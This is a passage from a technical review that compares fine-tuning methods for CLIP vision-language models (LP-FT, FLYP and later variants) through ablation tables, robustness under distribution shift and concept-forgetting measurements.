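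More than three quarters of the summed OOD gain comes from the two tasks with CLIP models. The 25-point gap on DomainNet is unusual because fine-tuning also scored lower than linear probing on sketches, the domain it trained on (84.5% against 89.4%). The gap reflects a failed fine-tuning run more than a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy.

In the ImageNet comparison, fine-tuning and LP-FT differ in more than the starting head. The fine-tuning runs tried learning rates of 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, while the second stage of LP-FT tried rates a tenth as large. Fine-tuning also used image augmentation and LP-FT did not. Kumar and colleagues report that the comparisons were not very sensitive to the learning rate, and that fine-tuning without augmentation was worse. In Wortsman and colleagues' runs, however, the learning rate had a large effect under distribution shift.

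Goyal and colleagues started FT from the zero-shot head, and in their comparison the lead of LP-FT over FT on the same four ImageNet variants falls from about 12.5 points to 5.6. The lead shrinks because FT does better, while LP-FT scores almost the same (60.9%). A zero-shot head, perhaps with a better learning rate, therefore seems to provide more than half of the gain from LP-FT, and the probe would account for the rest.

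LP-FT does not always beat linear probing under distribution shift. In an extra Living-17 experiment with CLIP ViT-B/16, linear probing scored 87.6% OOD, LP-FT 86.1% and fine-tuning 81.5%. The order was the same with a CLIP ResNet-50, and LP-FT had the best ID accuracy in both cases.

### Evidence about the mechanism

Kumar and colleagues tested several consequences of the theory. They first let each method choose its settings and stopping point using the shifted test data, which would fix fine-tuning's problem if it were only training for too long. Linear probing still did better on average, by 67.1% to 61.3%. They then used weaker pretrained features, from the older MoCo-v1, on Living-17. Fine-tuning now did better under shift, by 71% to 66%, as in the example with *b*₁ = 0.8.

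Two milder fixes also helped, as the theory suggests. On Living-17, a tenfold learning rate for the head raised OOD accuracy from 77.7% to 80.4%, and a penalty on moving the encoder's weights raised it to 80.0%. LP-FT reached 82.6%.

The most direct test measures how far each image's vector moves during training. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the vectors of ID images by an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. This more than tenfold drop fits the claim that the encoder changes less when fine-tuning starts with a good head, though LP-FT also tends to work best with lower learning rates, which would reduce movement too.

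The gap between ID and OOD images fits the linear model less well. In that model, features in directions perpendicular to the training data do not move at all. ID vectors did move farther than OOD vectors in nine of ten comparisons, but on Living-17 the OOD vectors moved almost 90% as far. Real pictures of unfamiliar animals evidently share most of their directions with the training pictures.

Nam, Heo and Lee (2024, *Lipsum-FT*) repeated the measurement on CLIP vision transformers that started from the zero-shot head. They trained on DomainNet's photographs and tested on its paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. This time the vectors of the shifted images moved farther than those of photographs, the opposite of what the theory requires. They attribute this to the theory's assumptions that the network is linear and that shifted data is perpendicular to the training data.

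Their accuracy figures also show that a poor starting head cannot be the only reason that fine-tuning harms robustness. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 already classified 82.5% of the photographs correctly, so its head was good by ordinary standards. Fine-tuning raised this accuracy to 88.5% but lowered mean accuracy on the four shifts from 58.3% to 54.7%.

Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the link between the image encoder and the text encoder. They scored images against 10,000 random strings of text before and after fine-tuning, and called the mean squared change in score the "energy gap". Among the methods they compared, those with a larger gap tended to have a lower ratio of OOD to ID accuracy. This is a correlation among a handful of methods, all of which keep the text encoder fixed.

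### What follows for contrastive fine-tuning

FLYP starts from the zero-shot head, so its alignment error φ should be small where the class-name prompts already work and large where they don't. FLYP should therefore distort the encoder little on ImageNet (68.3% zero-shot) and more on iWildCam (zero-shot macro F1 of 8.7).

Zero-shot scores depend on the quality of both the head and the encoder. Linear probing shows what a fitted head could achieve on the same frozen encoder, so it gives a fairer reference for judging the zero-shot head. In Goyal and colleagues' results, the zero-shot head falls short of the probe by 11.6 points on ImageNet, 27.8 on FMoW and 35.8 on iWildCam. Ranking the datasets by raw zero-shot score gives the same order.

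However, the prediction is weaker for iWildCam than it looks, because the theory also requires good features. On iWildCam, linear probing scored below fine-tuning even under shift, which suggests that the encoder needs to change. In that case, a large alignment error is not necessarily harmful. LP-FT clearly beat FT under shift on ImageNet but not on iWildCam, so replacing the zero-shot head with a fitted one helped more where the zero-shot head was already better. FLYP's ablations test the role of its head more directly.

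The linear model in the theory has a single ideal head for all data, but in practice the best head can depend on the data. For models trained on ImageNet, the zero-shot head is slightly more accurate than the linear probe under distribution shift and much less accurate on ImageNet itself. Yet fine-tuning from the probe produces the more robust model, seemingly because the probe leaves less training error for the encoder to remove.

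The theory has no text encoder, but it can be extended with a linear one. Let a matrix *A* turn a text *t* into a vector, and let the score of a text for an image be (*At*)·(*Bx*). For any loss that depends only on these scores, including cross-entropy and the contrastive loss, gradient flow keeps *AA*ᵀ − *BB*ᵀ constant. The two encoders are coupled as the head and encoder were, and the image encoder still changes only along directions in the training images. In this simplified setting, the contrastive loss could protect robustness only by making the encoders move less or in a better direction. Scaling the vectors to length one, as CLIP does, breaks the exact conservation law.

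The choice of squared loss also matters, because under it a head that fits the training data perfectly leaves no gradient, so the encoder doesn't change. Cross-entropy always leaves some gradient, because no finite scores give the right class a probability of exactly 1. The contrastive loss leaves more, because its text-to-image half keeps evening out the scores of images within a class even after the model classifies them all correctly. FLYP would therefore change its encoders even if it started from an excellent zero-shot head.

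AdamW also departs from the model, because its separate step sizes break the conservation law. If we roughly approximate AdamW by moving *v* and *b*₁ by equal amounts at every step, the worked example would end at *v* = 0.68 instead of 0.79, which means more distortion from the same starting head.

In 2022, Goyal and colleagues left open why FLYP works. CaRot, a later method that builds on contrastive fine-tuning, has an error bound for shifted data that does not depend on the feature-distortion argument.

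## Ablation experiments: the loss, the text encoder or the head

FLYP changes several parts of standard fine-tuning at once, so a higher score does not tell us which change produced it. Ablation experiments remove or replace one part of a method and measure how much the accuracy changes. Five explanations compete for FLYP's lead over FT:

- The loss: FLYP trains with the contrastive loss instead of cross-entropy.
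- The text encoder: FLYP trains it, while FT discards it after building the starting head.
- The structure of class names: text embeddings place related classes, such as heron and crane, close together. FLYP's class vectors remain outputs of the text encoder throughout training, but FT can move each one independently.
- Prompt variety: drawing a random template for each picture adds noise, which may reduce overfitting.
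- The starting head: a head that already fits the task leaves less error for the image encoder to remove.

The starting head can't explain FLYP's lead over FT in the original paper, because Goyal and colleagues start FT from the same zero-shot head. It could explain part of a lead over an FT baseline with a random head, and it matters for the comparison with LP-FT, which starts from a fitted head. Goyal and colleagues hypothesise that FLYP works because its objective exactly matches the pretraining objective.

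### Changing one part of FLYP at a time

The table shows how far each altered version of ViT-B/16 scored above or below full FLYP, in points.

| Altered version of FLYP | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy replaces the contrastive loss (FLYP-CE) | −2 | −0.6 | much worse on ImageNet |
| Text encoder frozen | −2.5 | −1.3 | worse on ImageNet |
| Cross-entropy added, equal weight | −2.6 | −0.5 | FMoW +0.5 ID, −1.3 OOD; worse on ImageNet |
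| Cross-entropy added, ten times the weight | −5.0 | −2.7 | FMoW −0.1 ID, −1.3 OOD; worse on ImageNet |
| Half the batch size | about 0 | about 0 | −1 OOD on ImageNet, −0.5 OOD on FMoW |
| One template instead of 80 | – | – | no change on ImageNet |
| Repeated prompts masked | – | – | −1.3 on PatchCamelyon |

FLYP-CE is the most informative of these runs. At each step, the text encoder turns the prompts for all classes into vectors that serve as the head, and the cross-entropy loss is used to update both encoders. FLYP-CE has the same loss and starting head as FT, but its class vectors can change only through the weights of the text encoder. All classes share those weights, so a step that changes the vector for "heron" also changes the vector for "crane".

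If the reported drops are relative to the paper's main results, ID macro F1 on iWildCam rises from 48.1 for FT to about 50.2 for FLYP-CE and 52.2 for FLYP. Training the text encoder would then account for about half of FLYP's gain over FT, and using the contrastive loss for the other half.

The same subtraction for OOD puts FLYP-CE at 35.0, level with FT, which would mean the loss accounts for the whole 0.6-point gain. But that gain is smaller than the ±1.2 interval on FLYP's OOD score. The paper's appendix also gives a second pair of scores for FLYP and FT, and if the drop is relative to those, FLYP-CE scores 37.5, which is 2.7 points above FT. The text encoder would then account for most of the OOD gain. These runs show that the loss affects ID scores on iWildCam, but its effect at new camera sites remains unclear.

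On ImageNet, where FLYP's OOD gain over FT is largest, Goyal and colleagues report that FLYP-CE does "much worse" than FLYP. They plot the curves but give no numbers, so we can't divide the 5.4-point gain in the same way.

Switching the loss also changes several things at once. FLYP-CE compares each image with every class, while FLYP compares it only with the classes in the batch. FLYP-CE also drops the log *n*_c offset, which corrects for class imbalance, and the text-to-image half of the loss. Goyal and colleagues did not test these differences separately. Training with only the image-to-text half would be a simple first test.

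### Freezing the text encoder

In another run, Goyal and colleagues kept the contrastive loss but trained only the image encoder, so the class vectors remained the zero-shot head throughout training. On iWildCam, this lowered the scores by 2.5 points ID and 1.3 OOD. Subtracting these drops from the main results gives 49.7 ID and 34.3 OOD, about the same as LP-FT (49.7 and 34.7).

"Finetune Like You Pretrain" concludes that updating the text encoder is important, but the frozen-encoder run doesn't quite show that. Freezing the text encoder also freezes the class vectors, whereas FT and LP-FT can both adjust them. The drop in accuracy could mean that the text encoder has to learn, or just that the class vectors have to change. Contrastive training with free class vectors, as in FT's head, would distinguish the two.

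Neither the loss nor the text encoder alone accounts for all of FLYP's in-distribution gain on iWildCam. Switching the loss removes about 2 of the 4.1 points, and freezing the text encoder removes 2.5. These results support Goyal and colleagues' claim that both matter, but the out-of-distribution drops of 0.6 and 1.3 points are too close to the uncertainty to support it.

### Mixing the losses, prompts and batches

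If the contrastive loss mainly acted as a regulariser, combining it with cross-entropy might keep its benefits. Goyal and colleagues point out that earlier work on supervised training had added a contrastive term to cross-entropy in this way. When they added cross-entropy to FLYP, the iWildCam scores moved towards FT's:

| Loss | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
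| FLYP | 53.0 | 38.1 | 68.6 | 40.8 |
| FLYP plus cross-entropy | 50.4 | 37.6 | 69.0 | 39.5 |
| FLYP plus 10 × cross-entropy | 48.0 | 35.4 | 68.5 | 39.5 |
| FT | 48.0 | 34.8 | 68.5 | 39.5 |

With equal weights, the mixture keeps about half of FLYP's ID gain on iWildCam and 2.8 points of its 3.3-point OOD gain. On FMoW it has the highest ID accuracy of the four, although the paper describes the combination as worse both ID and OOD. The two losses may influence training unequally even with equal weights, because their gradients can differ greatly in size. These results show that adding cross-entropy weakens FLYP on iWildCam, but they are much weaker evidence about FMoW, where the differences are small.

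Prompt variety doesn't explain FLYP's advantage over FT. On ImageNet, FLYP does equally well with one template and with 80. On PatchCamelyon, Rendered SST2 and Flowers, it beats FT with a single template.

Masking repeated prompts on PatchCamelyon would lower FLYP's score from 90.3% to about 89.0%, eliminating its lead over FT (89.1%) and LP-FT (89.0%). This drop could come from the mismatch with pretraining, as Goyal and colleagues believe, or from the large margin that masking introduces. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it did not test a loss that differs from the pretraining loss without introducing a margin.

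The batch-size result doesn't fit the matching hypothesis well, because halving the batch made fine-tuning less like pretraining but reduced accuracy only slightly. For the hypothesis to hold, matching would have to mean using the same loss formula, not reproducing the same training conditions.

### A second test of the loss

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) provides a later, independent comparison. Its method, CaRot, adds two terms to the contrastive loss. One is an orthogonality penalty on the final matrix of the image encoder, which encourages the image vectors to use more independent directions. The other is self-distillation, which trains the model to agree with a slowly updated average of its own past weights.

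They trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with and without each of the three parts. Rows without the contrastive loss use standard cross-entropy fine-tuning instead.

| Extra terms | Cross-entropy ID | Contrastive ID | Cross-entropy OOD | Contrastive OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 82.7 | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 81.5 | 82.5 | 59.1 | 59.5 |
| Self-distillation | 82.2 | 83.0 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
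| Both | 82.2 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.6 |

The contrastive version is better in all eight comparisons. Its ID lead is 0.9 to 1.2 points, close to FLYP's 1.2-point lead over FT in the original paper. Its OOD lead varies more, from 0.4 points with the orthogonality penalty to 2.4 with both terms.

Without extra terms, FLYP's OOD lead over FT is 1.9 points, about a third of the 5.4 in Goyal and colleagues' paper. Most of the difference comes from the FT baseline, which scores 57.5% OOD here and 54.8% in that paper, while FLYP scores 59.4% and 60.2%. As in the comparison with StarFT's baselines, FLYP's lead depends mainly on how well FT does.

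Cross-entropy with self-distillation reaches 60.7% out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, 1.3 points above plain contrastive fine-tuning, so adding self-distillation can recover more robustness than switching to the contrastive loss. However, its ImageNet accuracy is half a point lower than with contrastive fine-tuning. Adding self-distillation to the contrastive loss raises OOD accuracy by 2.9 points.

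The contrastive loss also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Oh and colleagues measure it by expected calibration error, which is zero when, for example, 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Under distribution shift, the contrastive loss reduced this error from 0.219 to 0.184 without extra terms, and from 0.170 to 0.077 with self-distillation.

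These runs differ in more than the loss, because the contrastive runs train the text encoder and the cross-entropy runs, which follow standard fine-tuning, do not. Oh and colleagues' table therefore confirms that FLYP's combination of changes helps on ImageNet, but unlike the FLYP-CE ablation, it can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of training the text encoder.

### How much of the gain LP-FT also achieves

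LP-FT keeps the cross-entropy loss, so comparing it with FLYP shows which gains are possible without the contrastive loss. The table uses Goyal and colleagues' main results without weight interpolation.

| Test data | LP-FT minus FT | FLYP minus FT | FLYP minus LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ID | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet OOD | 5.7 | 5.4 | −0.3 |
| iWildCam ID | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| iWildCam OOD | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
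| FMoW ID | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| FMoW OOD | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

On ImageNet, starting fine-tuning from a linear-probe head raises OOD accuracy by 5.7 points over FT, and FLYP raises it by 5.4. FLYP's only advantage over the linear-probe head is 0.8 points of ID accuracy. The 5.4-point gain alone therefore doesn't show that the contrastive loss preserves robustness, because a better starting head gives about the same gain.

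FLYP starts from the same zero-shot head as FT, so it must reach OOD accuracy similar to LP-FT's by some route other than the initial head. FLYP and LP-FT might reduce the same damage, in which case combining them would add little, or they might reduce different kinds of damage, in which case their gains would add up. After weight interpolation, FLYP is 1.4 points ahead of LP-FT under shift, a hint that the two models differ even when their uninterpolated scores match.

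Oh and colleagues' figures for ViT-B/16 support the ImageNet accounting at a smaller scale. LP-FT improves on their FT baseline by 2.4 points OOD, and FLYP improves on it by 1.9. However, LP-FT's entries in the main table average 61.3% over the four shifted sets other than ObjectNet, while a second table in the same paper gives 59.4%. FLYP has 60.6% in both, so it is either 0.7 points behind LP-FT or 1.2 points ahead, depending on which table is right.

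The contribution of each component changes more on other CLIP models. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy and the mean accuracy over the five shifts that Oh and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 and the larger ViT-L/14.

| Method | ResNet-50 ID | ResNet-50 OOD | ViT-L/14 ID | ViT-L/14 OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.8 | 42.5 | 75.6 | 70.9 |
| FT | 76.2 | 42.0 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| LP-FT | 76.3 | 41.6 | 84.7 | 64.1 |
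| FLYP | 76.2 | 42.7 | 86.2 | 71.4 |

On ViT-L/14, FLYP beats FT by 5.5 points out of distribution, while LP-FT is 1.9 points worse than FT, so a fitted head can't account for FLYP's gain on this model. On ResNet-50, all three methods are within about a point of one another.

The ViT-L/14 result is the best evidence in these comparisons that FLYP does something LP-FT doesn't, but its strength depends on how well Oh and colleagues tuned LP-FT. Their LP-FT also trails FT by half a point on ImageNet itself, whereas it led by 0.4 points in Goyal and colleagues' ViT-B/16 results, so its second stage may have used unsuitable settings. Goyal and colleagues' results can't be used to check this because they did not report LP-FT for ViT-L/14 on the full ImageNet training set.

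### What iWildCam says about the starting head

According to the feature-distortion theory, fine-tuning from a bad starting head damages the encoder. FLYP's zero-shot head trails a linear probe by much more on iWildCam than on ImageNet, while LP-FT starts from the probe on both. If the starting head determined FLYP's results, FLYP should do worse relative to LP-FT on iWildCam than on ImageNet.

The results are the opposite of what the theory predicts, but they are too noisy to refute it. Under distribution shift, FLYP is 0.3 points behind LP-FT on ImageNet and 0.9 points ahead on iWildCam, where the lead has an uncertainty of about 1.3 points. FLYP's largest lead over LP-FT in the comparison is 2.5 points, on in-distribution (ID) iWildCam data, but the theory is about out-of-distribution (OOD) error.

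The theory may not apply to iWildCam, because the pretrained features there probably need to change. Testing the theory directly on FLYP would require measuring how far image vectors move during contrastive fine-tuning, as Kumar and colleagues did for FT and LP-FT. Goyal and colleagues did not measure this.

### An untested explanation for iWildCam

The log *n*_c offset in the image-to-text half of the loss favours rare classes, and macro F1 counts every species equally, so the offset may explain part of FLYP's advantage on iWildCam. Goyal and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

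Suppose one training photograph in 5,000 shows a rare species. Under cross-entropy, every photograph of another animal lowers the rare species' score, and only one photograph in 5,000 raises it. With FLYP and a batch of 256, the species appears in only about 5% of batches. In the rest, its prompt is absent from the loss, so no photograph directly lowers its score. The rare species is therefore at less of a disadvantage against common ones, which should help the model find more of its photographs.

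Switching to cross-entropy (FLYP-CE) removes the offset along with the other features of the contrastive loss, and it lowered ID macro F1 by about 2 points. Unless the other features were harmful, the offset contributes at most about 2 points. It also can't explain FLYP's 0.8-point ID lead over LP-FT on ImageNet, because the classes there are nearly balanced.

Reporting plain accuracy on iWildCam beside macro F1 would test, without new training, whether the offset explains FLYP's lead over FT. If it does, the lead should shrink or disappear in plain accuracy, because the test photographs come mostly from common species. Subtracting log class frequencies from FT's scores, the control suggested with the loss derivation, would test the same conjecture.

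### The missing factorial experiment

A factorial experiment tests every combination of its factors, which shows each factor's effect with the others held fixed. For FLYP, the factors are the loss, the starting head, and whether training changes the class vectors directly or through the text encoder. Two options for each factor give eight combinations, and Goyal and colleagues tested four.

| Starting head | How the class vectors change | Cross-entropy | Contrastive loss |
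|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Directly | FT | missing |
| Zero-shot | Through the text encoder | FLYP-CE | FLYP |
| Fitted to the task | Directly | LP-FT | missing |
| Fitted to the task | Through the text encoder | missing | missing |

(The run with a frozen text encoder falls outside the table because its class vectors never change.)

The most useful missing run would use the contrastive loss with class vectors that start as the zero-shot head and are trained directly. It would differ from FT only in the loss, so it would test the loss without involving the text encoder. The runs with a fitted head would show whether the gains of LP-FT and FLYP are additive. In a model that keeps its text encoder, one could fit the head by training the text encoder with the image encoder frozen, which is the contrastive equivalent of linear probing, and then train both encoders.

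The experiment would be feasible for ViT-B/16 on iWildCam. With Goyal and colleagues' search over 25 settings, the eight combinations would take 200 training runs, not counting repeats. Every combination would need the same search, and the results should include complete interpolation curves, because training settings have already changed the size of FLYP's reported lead several times.

### Training on ImageNet with the contrastive loss from scratch

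All these ablations start from a CLIP model that is already robust, so they can't show where its robustness came from. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* by training models from scratch. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures, which let them train a contrastive model and an ordinary classifier on the same images.

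The two kinds of model had about the same effective robustness, far less than OpenAI's CLIP. Replacing the untrained text encoder with OpenAI's pretrained one raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 35.6%, or to 38.3% with that encoder frozen, but did not increase effective robustness. So a text encoder pretrained on 400 million captions doesn't by itself make the image encoder robust.

Fang and colleagues also trained a contrastive model with class-name templates instead of the captions, so the training pairs had the same form as in FLYP. The table compares this model with the classifier.

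| Training on the same ImageNet pictures | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss with class-name templates | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Cross-entropy classifier | 48.7 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 15.7 |

The contrastive model is 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on every shifted set, by 2 points on average. It also used a different optimiser and fewer epochs, so the gap may not be due to the loss. Still, there is no sign that contrastive training on class names creates robustness. On all of ImageNet, contrastive training with templates reached 76.6%, about the same as the 77.15% cited for a standard ResNet-50.

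Changing the pictures had a much larger effect. Fang and colleagues trained an image encoder without text on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, then fine-tuned it with cross-entropy on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions contained an ImageNet class name. This model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the pictures and captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

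Cross-entropy training can produce a robust model when the training images are diverse. When FT on ImageNet reduces robustness, the narrow range of ImageNet photographs probably contributes as much as the loss function. FLYP trains on the same photographs, which limits how much robustness we can expect it to preserve.

### Class names against web captions

A more recent paper, *Finetune Like You Pretrain: Boosting Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-language Models* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), varies the data and the loss during adversarial fine-tuning. This method creates images during training with tiny changes computed to make the model misclassify them, and teaches the model to handle them. The usual version, TeCoA, does this on ImageNet with cross-entropy against class-name prompts.

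AdvFLYP uses the contrastive loss on a million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M, a public web collection. A variant called "naive FLYP" uses the contrastive loss on ImageNet with class-name prompts. The table gives mean accuracy on 14 other classification datasets for the smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, under an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255.

| Fine-tuning data and loss | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
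|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no fine-tuning | 0.1 | 62.0 |
| ImageNet class names, cross-entropy (TeCoA) | 32.2 | 51.4 |
| ImageNet class names, contrastive loss (naive FLYP) | 31.2 | 51.7 |
| Web captions, contrastive loss (AdvFLYP) | 34.9 | 54.3 |

In this experiment, changing the data affected accuracy much more than changing the loss. With the ImageNet data unchanged, switching from cross-entropy to the contrastive loss lowered accuracy under attack by 0.9 points and raised ordinary accuracy by 0.3. Switching from ImageNet class names to web captions raised accuracy under attack by 3.7 points and ordinary accuracy by 2.6.

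Web data differs from ImageNet with class names in both its pictures and its text. To separate the two effects, Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model write a caption for each ImageNet picture and repeated the contrastive training. The results were better than those of earlier methods but not as good as with web data, so both the richer text and the more diverse pictures seem to help.

Xing and colleagues also found that training the text encoder hurt accuracy. In a version of AdvFLYP with extra penalties on changes to the image vectors and scores, training both encoders lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9% and ordinary accuracy from 55.8% to 53.8%. Goyal and colleagues found the opposite on iWildCam. The methods' different goals may explain this, since FLYP adapts the class vectors to the classes it will be tested on, while AdvFLYP needs class vectors that still work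 for 14 datasets it never trained on.

The difference in goals also limits what AdvFLYP's results show about FLYP. On ImageNet, AdvFLYP with extra penalties has 52.4% ordinary accuracy, against 61.7% for a cross-entropy method trained on ImageNet. Web captions are a poor substitute for labelled pictures if the aim is to classify ImageNet's classes. AdvFLYP's results are evidence against a general claim that the contrastive loss preserves CLIP's abilities when the captions are only class names, but they don't contradict FLYP's gains on the task it trains on.

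### When continued pretraining makes CLIP worse

Continuing to train CLIP with its own loss on web captions can reduce its accuracy, so matching the pretraining process isn't enough to make fine-tuning safe. In *Tune-Up Open-Weight CLIP*, Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued contrastive training of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on DFN-12M, a filtered collection of captioned web pictures, using two standard pretraining programs. With both, ImageNet accuracy dropped sharply in the first epoch, and further training did not easily recover it. The drop also occurred when they fine-tuned a model on the same data as its pretraining, so a change in the data can't be the cause.

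They attribute the drop to "cold-start bias". The optimiser normally relies on running averages of past gradients, which are missing when someone downloads only a model's weights. The contrastive loss adds another difficulty because its denominators should cover the whole dataset, and a batch gives only a rough estimate of them.

For a training algorithm that keeps running estimates of the denominators, Mehta and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps needed to bring the gradient down to size ε:

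$$
T = O\!\left(\frac{n\,(\Delta_0 + U_0) + B\,M_0}{B^2\,\epsilon^4}\right)
$$

Here *n* is the number of training pairs and *B* is the batch size. Δ₀ is how far the starting loss lies above its minimum, *M*₀ is the squared error in the starting average of the gradient, and *U*₀ is the error in the starting estimates of the denominators. When training starts from random weights, Δ₀ is large and the other terms matter little. A pretrained model starts with a small Δ₀, so errors in the starting estimates can account for most of the bound.

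The bound supports the explanation but does not prove it, because it describes how long training may take to converge, not how far accuracy falls on the way. It also gives more weight to errors in the denominators than to the missing gradient averages, because it multiplies *U*₀ by *n* and *M*₀ by *B*, and *n* is far larger than *B* for a large dataset.

The TuneCLIP method starts with a warm-up pass over the data that updates only the running statistics and keeps the weights frozen. It then trains with a modified contrastive loss that stops pushing a mismatched pair apart once its similarity is far enough below that of the true pair. The reported gains for SigLIP, a later model of the same kind as CLIP, are up to 2.5 points on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Because TuneCLIP also changes the loss, these gains do not measure the effect of the warm-up alone.

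FLYP also starts without the old gradient averages, so it may have the same problem. Its ImageNet accuracy rises by 14 points during fine-tuning, which could hide an early loss of general ability that shows up only on shifted data. But a labelled task has few distinct texts, so a batch should estimate the denominators better than in web training. Running the warm-up before both FLYP and FT, with no other changes, would show whether a cold start reduces either method's accuracy on shifted data.

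## Tests outside the training task: forgotten concepts and shortcuts

Every shifted test set discussed so far shares its classes with the training task. But CLIP can also recognise textures, traffic signs and satellite scenes, and fine-tuning on one of these may make it worse at the others. Tests on other datasets give only limited support to the idea that FLYP, by keeping the pretraining loss, preserves more of these abilities than cross-entropy does.

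### Measuring forgetting with a new head

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, use the term concept forgetting for a fall in what the image encoder can recognise on tasks other than the one used for fine-tuning. Write *A*(*f*, *D*) for the accuracy of a linear probe fitted to the vectors that encoder *f* produces on dataset *D*. With *f*₀ as the original encoder and *f*₁ as the fine-tuned one, their measure is

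$$
\Delta_{\text{LP}}(D) = A(f_1, D) - A(f_0, D)
$$

where *D* plays no part in the fine-tuning. A negative value means forgetting. For example, a probe on the original ViT-B/32 classifies 94.9% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly. After FLYP on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, a new probe on the same photographs reaches 76.9%, so the change is −18.0 points.

Each probe is trained on labelled pictures from *D*, so the measure tests whether the image vectors still separate the classes, not whether class names still match the right pictures. Mukhoti and colleagues chose it because fine-tuning the image encoder can misalign its vectors with the text encoder's even when the classes remain easy to separate.

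The comparison covers six methods: FLYP, FLYP-CE, FT, LP-FT and two versions of L2-SP, which penalises movement of the weights. One version of L2-SP starts the head from the class names and the other from a linear probe. The ten fine-tuning tasks are GTSRB, ImageNet, Cars, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, DTD (textures), EuroSAT and RESISC45 (land seen from above), MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives the change in probe accuracy averaged over the other datasets. These averages always leave out ImageNet, and the ImageNet row also leaves out the two CIFAR sets because ImageNet contains their classes.

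| ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on | FLYP | FLYP-CE | FT | LP-FT | L2-SP, probed head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.0 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | −3.4 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| DTD | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.0 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| EuroSAT | −6.7 | −5.4 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| GTSRB | −8.5 | −3.8 | −5.9 | −0.9 | +1.2 |
| MNIST | −8.6 | −7.5 | −8.8 | −6.0 | +1.5 |
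| RESISC45 | −5.4 | −3.3 | −3.8 | −2.3 | +0.7 |
| SVHN | −10.7 | −10.4 | −11.1 | −8.7 | −2.1 |
| ImageNet | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| **Mean** | −5.1 | −3.9 | −4.4 | −2.6 | +0.3 |

FLYP forgets more than FLYP-CE and LP-FT on nine of the ten tasks, all except Cars, and more than FT on seven. FLYP and FLYP-CE both train the image and text encoders and differ only in the loss, so the contrastive loss seems to add to the forgetting. Training the text encoder does not look like the cause, because FLYP-CE also trains it and forgets slightly less than FT on average.

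The GTSRB averages understate the damage because they include SVHN, where probe accuracy rose by 17 to 18 points for all four methods without a weight penalty. Learning to read traffic signs also helps with house numbers. Over the other seven datasets, the average changes are −12.3 points for FLYP, −6.7 for FLYP-CE, −9.1 for FT and −3.7 for LP-FT.

Mukhoti and colleagues ran each combination once, so small gaps, such as those between FLYP, FLYP-CE and FT on SVHN, are weak evidence of a real difference. They also used the same learning rate (10⁻⁵), weight decay and batch size (128) for every method, and a different learning rate might change the ranking.

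### Forgetting after ImageNet fine-tuning

ImageNet covers far more kinds of object than a dataset of digits or traffic signs, and fine-tuning on it does less harm. Mukhoti and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment on four CLIP models, averaging the results over DTD, EuroSAT, GTSRB, RESISC45 and SVHN.

| Model | FLYP | FLYP-CE | FT | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −4.2 | −3.9 | −4.0 | −3.4 |
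| ViT-B/32 | −3.7 | −2.5 | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | −2.9 | −2.2 | −2.9 | −1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | −2.4 | −1.6 | −2.3 | −1.5 |

Larger models forget less, but the methods rank in nearly the same order. On ViT-B/16, the model used for most of FLYP's published results, FLYP forgets as much as FT, while LP-FT forgets about 40% less. In Goyal and colleagues' runs, by contrast, FLYP beat FT by more than 5 points on shifted ImageNet pictures. FLYP may keep CLIP's knowledge of ImageNet's objects in unfamiliar styles without keeping its knowledge of textures or satellite images.

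These numbers depend on the choice of test sets. With FLYP, the ViT-B/32 model lost 3.7 points in this table but only 1.6 in the ten-task table, where the average also includes Cars and MNIST, so accuracy on those two together must have risen. ImageNet accuracy is also unusually high. ViT-B/16 reaches 85.2% to 85.6% with the four methods, compared with 81.4% to 82.6% in Goyal and colleagues' runs. The paper does not explain the difference, so comparing methods within the study is safer than comparing its results with those of other papers.

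### Keeping the image vectors in place

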